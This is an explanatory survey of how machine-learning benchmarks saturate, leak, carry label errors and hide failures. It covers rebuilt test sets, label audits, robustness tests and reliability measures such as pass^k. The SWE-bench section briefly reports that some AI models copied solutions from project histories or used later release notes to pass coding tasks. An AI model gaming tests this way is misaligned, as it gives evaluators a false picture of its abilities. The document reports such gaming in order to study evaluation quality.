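A benchmark that every good model passes may have served its purpose. If it covers grade-school arithmetic properly and the best models answer everything correctly, then they can do grade-school arithmetic, and researchers don't need harder problems to prove it. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself, and as a problem only when it does not reflect mastery of the task.

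If a test is valid, a tie among the top models can mean that they have mastered the task. But a poor test can also produce a tie. Its questions may have leaked, it may be too small to show the difference between models, or its average score may hide a weakness they all share. Telling these explanations apart from mastery requires further evidence.

One way to check a saturated benchmark is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Models that have mastered the task should score about as well as before, while models that have memorized the old questions should do worse. Another is to examine the questions that the best models still get wrong. If most of them are faulty, there is little left to learn from the benchmark, but if they share some property, such as long sentences or large numbers, the models have a weakness that the average score didn't show.

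Researchers can also keep the questions and score them more strictly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each built around one original question. On single tries, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%, which looks like saturation. When a model had to succeed every time to get credit for a family, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

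The stricter rule spread the leaders over about twelve points instead of two. Scoring 136 families instead of 544 prompts also made the scores noisier, but the noise grew less than the gap did. So part of the tie on single tries came from the scoring rule.

Scattered mistakes could account for most of the drop to 85.8%, since four independent tries at 96% to 98% each would all succeed between 85% and 92% of the time. Across the 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, a specific weakness that a developer would not learn about from the scores of 96% to 98% alone.

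The accuracy that counts as mastery depends on how the model is used. A model that is right 97% of the time may be good enough to suggest labels for holiday photographs. An agent that must get twenty steps right in a row, with 97% accuracy on each, would finish only about 54% of its tasks if the errors are independent.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as wrong answers, leaked questions and unbalanced data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. These benchmarks were more often saturated than the others, but they were also nearly two years older on average. In their slides, they call saturation on a test with known validity problems the worst case, because people may conclude that a question about a model's abilities is settled when it is not.

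## What happens when test sets are rebuilt or their labels corrected

Researchers can check whether a heavily reused benchmark is still informative by rebuilding its test set. They follow the original procedure as closely as they can, collect examples that nobody has tuned a model on, and compare the old models' scores and rankings on the new and original test sets. If years of reuse had made the benchmark uninformative, the newest models' scores should drop the most, because their developers had seen the most earlier results, and the rankings should start to change.

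Lower scores alone would not show that reuse did the damage. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide the difference into three parts:

old score − new score = effect of tuning to the old test + effect of a different mix of examples + sampling luck

A lower score on a rebuilt test set can come from chance, tuning to the old test set, or harder examples. Chance is the easiest to assess, since it moves a score on 10,000 images by about a point at most. Separating the other two causes requires testing many models of different ages, because tuning should inflate the old scores of later models most, while harder examples should lower every model's new score.

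### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 was a good candidate for rebuilding because its creators had picked its images from a collection of 80 million thumbnails, filed by keyword, and had left many unused. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword so that the new set would have the same mix. This step mattered because the mix is hard to guess from the class names. The most common keyword among the airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One member of the team then chose candidates, as paid students had done for the original, and another reviewed them. The team removed near-duplicates and ran no classifier until the set was finished. The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

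ImageNetV2, a rebuilt test set for ImageNet, has 10,000 images, again taken from the photo site Flickr. They were uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals, and paid online workers checked them.

| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10: a standard ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31, 31 |
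| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Under ImageNet's five-guess rule, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. Yet the order hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

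CIFAR-10: new score ≈ 1.69 × old score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score ≈ 1.11 × old score − 20.2

Each percentage point of accuracy that researchers had gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Heavy overfitting to the old test set would have made the gains on the new one smaller than those on the old.

Percentage-point drops are a poor measure of whether later models were also more robust, because the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points at 98% than at 86%. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple account in which every image has a difficulty and every model a skill. It works best on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 98.4% becomes 2.14 and 95.5% becomes 1.70. On that scale, the three CIFAR-10 models in the table lose 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45, and making all the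 images harder by the same amount would explain nearly the whole pattern. Later models had apparently not overfitted more than earlier ones, but they had not become noticeably more robust either.

The same results look worse when stated as errors. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, almost tripling, while the random-features method's error rate nearly doubled. The old test was still a good way to choose a model, but it would have badly underestimated how often that model would fail, even on pictures from the same source.

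The stable ranking also owes something to the wide range of models, whose original scores ran from 83% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 83% on ImageNet. Close competitors did trade places. In the 2018 experiment, the top five CIFAR-10 models had original scores between 96.9% and 97.1%, and the fifth of them came second on the new images. (With only 2,000 images, the new order of those five is not very reliable either.)

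This test also wouldn't detect overfitting if reuse had inflated all the old scores by about the same amount, because the ranking would hold and the line would look just as straight. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Ruling it out requires test data set aside when the benchmark was first made.

### The dispute over why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the images. ImageNet's creators had shown each candidate picture to several workers and kept it if most of them accepted it as an example of its category, such as goldfish. The share of workers who accept a picture is its selection frequency. The team made three new test sets by selecting pictures in different ways from the same Flickr pool, and removed the wrong labels from each set by hand.

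| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original ImageNet images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted pictures per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The ImageNetV2 results above are for the matched set, one of three versions. All three have valid pictures and correct labels, but classifiers' average scores on them span 14 points, about the same as the range among AlexNet's successors. Because a small change in how people pick the pictures affects scores this much, Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers are brittle.

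Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the change had not been so small. Recht and colleagues had matched the sets using only about ten workers' votes per picture, which is a noisy measure. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If each coin is flipped ten times, any fair coins that land heads every time will have the same record as the trick coins, but they are still fair. Similarly, the raw Flickr results contained many doubtful pictures, so a new picture's high vote was more likely to be due to chance than the same vote for an ImageNet picture.

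To check, they collected 40 new votes per picture. ImageNetV2 had been slightly ahead in the original votes, at 73% against 71%, but was behind in the new ones, at 80.7% against 85.2%. They also found that matching with five of the original votes per picture instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noisy votes were the cause. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that it explained 8.1 of the 11.7 points, leaving 3.6, give or take 1.5.

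Those 3.6 points include the effects of both tuning to the old test and every other difference between the two sets, so reuse can't explain much. However, it would be wrong to treat the other 8.1 points as just an artifact.

The harder images in ImageNetV2 are still correctly labeled, and a deployed model will encounter many like them. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the original ones.

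### Test data that someone had set aside

MNIST offers a cleaner experiment because its creators made 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost for about 25 years. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the original government collection and named the result QMNIST. They worked out the forgotten image processing by comparing their digits with the official ones almost pixel by pixel.

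| Method | Errors on the official 10,000 | Errors on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Nearest neighbors | 2.95% | 3.19% |

All the methods did worse on the recovered digits, making between 8% and 43% more errors. Their ranking stayed the same, except that VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which were nearly tied, swapped places. Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use does make test sets less reliable, but far less than people had feared. Part of the modest rise in errors may be due to chance, because every method was tested on the same two batches of digits. If the official batch happened to be a little easier, all the methods would have made fewer errors on it.

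The competition website Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, whose scores decide the winner. Both parts have the same mix of examples, so a large gap between the scores would suggest overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

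In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, average scores on the public and private parts of the test set were mostly within two points of each other, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps. One lacked a properly random split, and the other four had very little test data. In one of those four, all of the roughly 4,000 examples came from brain recordings of seven people. The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was only about one point in the most popular competitions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

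They chose not to study changes in rank, because when hundreds of participants have nearly equal scores, chance alone will reorder them. They therefore show only that scores change little when the mix of examples stays the same. The evidence that rankings are stable comes from the rebuilt image sets, where the mix changed somewhat.

Individual contestants can still overfit if they try. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboards, so it compares agents with the private ones. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top entry on a leaderboard for search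 engines would be expected to rank third or fourth on a private set of queries, although that set had only 45 of them.

### New arithmetic problems for language models

For language models, a rebuilt test can catch contamination as well as tuning.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where their answers differed from the intended ones. The final set contained 1,205 of the 2,108 drafted problems.

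The comparison is only fair if the new problems are no harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.
- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and paid them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones may be slightly easier.
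- Two language models from before GSM8K's publication, which could not have seen it, did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. At 90% accuracy, a model's two scores could differ by about 2.3 points by chance, so the large drops are real, but slight overfitting in the leading models could have gone unnoticed.

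Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test questions word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that these models had partly memorized the test, though memorization does not fully explain the drops.

Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. The leading models showed little sign of overfitting, either because their developers had kept the test out of the training data or because the models were capable enough to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test from the training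 data for that model alone.

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without showing it the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first circulated in 2024. For example, a developer who knows that MMLU scores are widely reported might add many multiple-choice exams to the training data. A fresh set of multiple-choice questions would not expose this, because the model really has become better at answering them. This isn't cheating, but it can make one model family look more capable than another that has simply had less of this training.

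One way to correct for unequal preparation is to train every model a little further on the same task-specific data before the test. In charts published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, newer models seemed to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of computing power before this adjustment. Afterward, old and new models followed the same curve.

More recent checks mostly show the same pattern. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), rewording the questions lowered scores but left rankings fairly stable. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares 25 entries on public and held-out tasks. Scores differed by 2.7 points on average, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.87, so only about 20 of the 300 pairs of entries changed order. Because the benchmark is new, this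 mainly shows that its tasks are consistent, but not whether the public tasks will stay reliable after years of use.

### Hardt's case for rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt uses results like these to explain why benchmarks have helped the field progress despite their flaws. Hardt accepts nearly all the usual complaints, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do, but credits the progress to model rankings, which carry over between datasets much better than accuracy figures do. Hardt calls these rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

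By this argument, researchers could break the textbook rule against reusing the test set and still make progress because they used the scores mainly to decide which of two methods was better, and those decisions were mostly right. The argument also supports much of the critics' case, since a ranking cannot show whether even the best model is good enough to use.

Hardt limits the claim largely to the ImageNet era, when everyone trained on the same data, which developers of language models no longer do. Many benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates the same difficulties as combining votes in an election. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders, and rankings based on more varied tasks are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. Using models as judges doesn't remove the need for human labels. When the model under test is at least as good as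 the judge, even the best statistical correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

A saturated benchmark also cannot reliably rank the leading models, and tests said to cover the same skill sometimes give conflicting results. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compares how eight models rank on different sets of questions for the same use, and in some cases the order reverses. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* described Hardt as considering benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

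### How label audits work

A label audit keeps the existing test examples and checks their labels. Rechecking every label by hand is slow, so auditors usually start by using models to flag labels that may be wrong.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, flagged examples where a trained model confidently predicted a different label from the original, then asked online workers to compare the two. The workers agreed that the original was wrong in only 51% of the flagged cases, which shows why the human check is necessary. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten well-known test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong labels, so the errors could affect which model scored best.

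Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the ImageNet validation images and allowed several labels for images that show several things. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. The best models' predictions matched the new labels more closely than the original labels did. Models had still improved, but part of the apparent progress among the top models came from better imitating patterns in ImageNet's original labels. The 2026 re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues suggests the same.

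When an audit uses models to choose which labels people check, nobody reviews a wrong label that the models also predict. The audit therefore gives a minimum for the number of errors, and it is better at finding errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them.

### Real failures under the noise

By 2024, leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and many people assumed that the remaining 5% was label noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on fifteen older benchmarks. They gave the questions, or a random sample of them, to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken, such as a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty.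 They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 66 | 6 |
| VQA v2.0 (questions about pictures) | 600 | 352 | All relabeled |

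The GSM8K figures come to 9%, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 5%. Noise accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks.

On most of the cleaned benchmarks, however, every model still made mistakes. One Winograd question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Asked what got full of ink, most of the models chose the pen over the coffee. Vendrow and colleagues also found a pattern behind some of the errors. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. This systematic error appeared in benchmarks that researchers had stopped using because they considered them solved.

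If anything, the cleaning method favored the models, because it removed a bad question only if at least one model had been marked wrong on it, so the remaining failures are more convincing. The models date from around January 2025, and newer ones may well get the coffee question right, but in the 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, leading models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy.

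A perfect score on a cleaned test would not prove that a model is reliable. A model that answers all 274 remaining GSM8K questions correctly could still fail on about 1% of similar ones, by the rule of three.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Programming benchmarks use tests in place of labels, so a bad test does the same damage as a wrong label. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and has to change the code. Hidden tests, mostly written for the human programmer's original fix, then determine whether the change counts as correct.

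The original SWE-bench had many bad tests. In 2024, OpenAI assigned three software engineers to review each of 1,699 tasks, then published 500 of those that passed as a new set, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, the company reported that this set was also no longer fit for comparing leading models. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the remaining failures.

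The auditors took the 138 tasks that one of the company's older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests fail unless the solution contains a function named `get_annotation`.
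- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics function, while the tests also check the fixes for two others.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks and the rest were sound, the noise ceiling would be 83.6%, not far above the best score, but some models did pass such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it used the project's later release notes in its written reasoning to work out a parameter the description never required.

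This suggested contamination, so OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the audit confirms contamination but does not show how much it raised scores.

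OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a longer and harder test, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

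That implies a noise ceiling of about 70%, which the best model had already exceeded by ten points. Its score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

A model can pass some broken tasks because their tests check too little to reject an incomplete solution. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. A faultless model could still pass these tasks, so the ceiling is probably nearer 75%, which is still below the top score. A model may also guess what the hidden tests require, or already know it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark earlier, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

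OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it counts only tasks that a model could not fairly be expected to solve. It would put the highest achievable score between 76 and 85%.

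Both of OpenAI's audits started from suspicious tasks, and the first looked only at tasks that a model had trouble solving, so they were less likely to find bad work that the tests had accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this kind of error. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to adopt them. The maintainers would have rejected many that had passed the automated tests, so the pass rate overstates how much of the models' work a project would accept.

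## Failures found by altering or repeating the questions

Researchers can learn more about how a model gets its answers by altering the questions than by rebuilding the test set or correcting the answer key, which leaves the kind of question unchanged. They keep the task, change one thing that should not matter, and measure how far the score drops. If a classifier recognizes a teapot in a photograph but not in the same photograph with light snow added, its score on clean photographs overstates how well it recognizes teapots.

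Some alterations, like the snow, should leave the right answer unchanged, while others, like adding "not" to a sentence, should change it, and the test is then whether the model's answer changes too. Either way, someone has to check that people can still answer the altered questions, because a drop in score may only mean that the questions have become harder or stopped making sense.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

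In MNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, a model must classify the second of two sentences as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that BERT, which had raised the GLUE record in 2018, classified 84.1% of MNLI's test pairs correctly. They suspected that models were using a shortcut, answering "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

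| First sentence | Second sentence | Right answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Follows | Follows |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Does not follow | Follows |

The two first sentences contain the same words, so the shortcut gives the same answer for both. Only a model that accounts for who paid whom can get both right.

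Among MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 in which this shortcut gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Where it applies, its accuracy is therefore

2,158 ÷ (2,158 + 261) ≈ 89%

which is better than BERT's accuracy on MNLI as a whole. The exceptions are also too rare to matter much to the score. A model that got every one of them wrong would lose about 0.07 percentage points, or seven pairs on a 10,000-pair test with the same mix. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care", and a model could handle those with a second shortcut. (The strict rule covers only 0.6% of the pairs, so it cannot explain most of BERT's score. A looser tendency to answer "follows" when two sentences share many words could affect many more.)

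The team then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the shortcut is wrong half the time. They generated the pairs from templates and chose words that would be plausible in either role, so that a lawyer could visit a doctor or a doctor could visit a lawyer. The four models they tested, including BERT, were nearly always correct when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

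Online workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% on a sample of it, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first (75%) and pairs where it doesn't (77%), so the shortcut does not explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set, most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT's MNLI score moved only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that score alone could hardly have distinguished the repaired model from the faulty one. The repair was also incomplete. When the team left out passive examples in which the second sentence follows from the first, BERT got none of those right, probably because it had learned from the remaining passive examples that the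 second sentence never follows.

Later models did better on HANS. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu et al., 2020) reports that RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored about 77% on HANS and 89% on MNLI. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si et al., 2022) reports about 75% on HANS and 78% on MNLI for GPT-3, which was given a few examples instead of being trained on MNLI. GPT-3 scored lower on both tests, but the gap between its scores was about 3 points rather than 12, as one would expect if models pick up the shortcut from MNLI's training pairs.

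### Damaged pictures and unusual angles

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation images, including blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, each at five strengths. To score a model, they divided its errors on each kind of damage by those of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and averaged the 15 ratios.

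On clean images, the widely used network ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, which was 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%. On the damaged images, its error rate was on average only 23% lower than AlexNet's, so about half of the relative improvement carried over. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% on the clean images to about 39% on the damaged ones.

Photographs on the web tend to show objects the right way up and where one would expect them. To build ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues (2019) therefore paid people to photograph things in their own homes in positions, rooms and from angles that were assigned to them, so that a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. In the overlapping categories, the leading classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

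Part of that drop came from how the test was run. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction*, pointed out that many of the pictures show several objects and that the classifiers had received the whole scene. When Borji cropped the pictures to the intended object, the models recovered some of the lost accuracy but still did far worse than on ImageNet.

Models have since become much better at both tests. By 2020, a classifier that Xie and colleagues had trained with the help of 300 million unlabeled images made about 28% as many errors as AlexNet on ImageNet-C. OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, while a standard ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, 76.2%, scored only 32.6%. In 2022, Google's CoCa reached 82.7% on ObjectNet.

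### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where programmers write many small tests that each check one behavior. Their method, CheckList, tests language models with simple questions that have known answers, changes to the input that should not affect the answer, and changes that should shift the answer in a known direction.

They applied it to commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. Google's service failed 76.4% of one set of simple negations, such as "I didn't love the flight". Its verdict changed in 20.8% of cases when the only edit was to replace one place name with another, such as Dallas with Chicago. When the testers added a plainly negative remark to a message, the verdict became more positive 34.6% of the time.

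These percentages depend on the templates, because one misunderstood phrase can cause failures on hundreds of near-identical sentences. They are better read as a list of faults than as estimates of how often customers would meet them. Using CheckList, the Microsoft team responsible for another of the services found new bugs in a session of about five hours, even though it had already tested the service extensively. In a separate trial, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

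### Equal scores from different random seeds

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two networks that differ only in their seed usually get nearly the same test score, so researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

Models that score almost the same on a benchmark may perform differently when its images are altered. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet test, but about 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, where average accuracy was near 20%. With 50,000 images, sampling error would account for only about 0.2 of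 those 2.4 points.

A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The training data and the test score do not determine which of these models a developer gets, so the result depends on the random seed. How much the models differ depends on how the test is changed. On brightened images and on ObjectNet, the copies trained with different seeds scored within a few tenths of a point of each other.

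McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI with different seeds. Their MNLI scores all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The zero in the original HANS experiment was therefore partly bad luck. A developer who had tested several copies on HANS could have chosen one that did much better on these pairs with almost the same MNLI score.

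### Asking the same question several times

Current language models also make random choices when they answer, so the same model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. The measure pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the share it solves in all *k*. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

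Suppose three models each average 97% accuracy over repeated tries at the same 100 prompts. Model A has a 97% chance of being right on every prompt. Model B is always right on 97 prompts and always wrong on the other three. Model C is always right on 90 prompts and right 70% of the time on the other ten.

| | Single tries | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: errors scattered evenly | 97% | 100% | 88.5% |
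| Model B: three prompts always wrong | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Model C: ten unreliable prompts | 97% | 99.9% | 92.4% |

For model A, pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885. For model C, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.924. All three models have the same single-try score, but users would have quite different experiences with them. Model A's errors could occur on any prompt, whereas users could learn to avoid the three prompts model B gets wrong, and could catch many of model C's errors by asking each of its ten unreliable prompts twice.

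Pass^*k* is a strict measure. Researchers usually estimate it by running a prompt more than *k* times and calculating how often *k* randomly chosen tries would all be right. If a model gets five of six tries right and *k* is 4, only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain no wrong answer, so a single mistake lowers the score for that prompt from 1 to 1/3.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough test of this kind is Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. Its 544 easy prompts cover 20 basic abilities and are grouped in families of four. One prompt asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. In each family, three prompts change the wording, objects or layout of the original "seed" question but keep its logic (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). DeepMind ran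 each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without web search or code.

The exam combines the two methods, since a model has to cope with altered questions and with repeated ones. It has four main measures:

- Pass@1 is the share of single tries that are right.
- Family pass@4 gives credit for solving a family at least once in repeated tries.
- Family pass^4 gives credit only if all 16 answers are right, four on each of the four prompts.
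- The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass^4.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. All five reached 100% on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, at 92.4%. Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%. The gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points.

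With 136 families, these scores are rather imprecise. The standard error of a 92.4% score is about 2.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 88% to 97%. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that DeepMind calculated its own intervals by resampling whole families. Families are the right unit to resample because related prompts tend to fail together.

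### Whether the errors are independent

Set against 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, the 85.8% looks like little more than the effect of scattered mistakes. But 0.97⁴ is the chance of getting one prompt right four times, or four prompts right once each. A family requires 16 right answers, and if errors were independent the chance of that would be

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

The leading models did much better than this. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single tries correctly. If its errors had been independent, its family score would have been 70%, but it was 92.4%.

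The reason must be that its errors are concentrated, as they are for model C. About 2.2% of its answers were wrong, and nearly all of those must have been in the 7.6% of families where it did not get full credit. It therefore got roughly 29% of the answers in those families wrong (2.2 ÷ 7.6).

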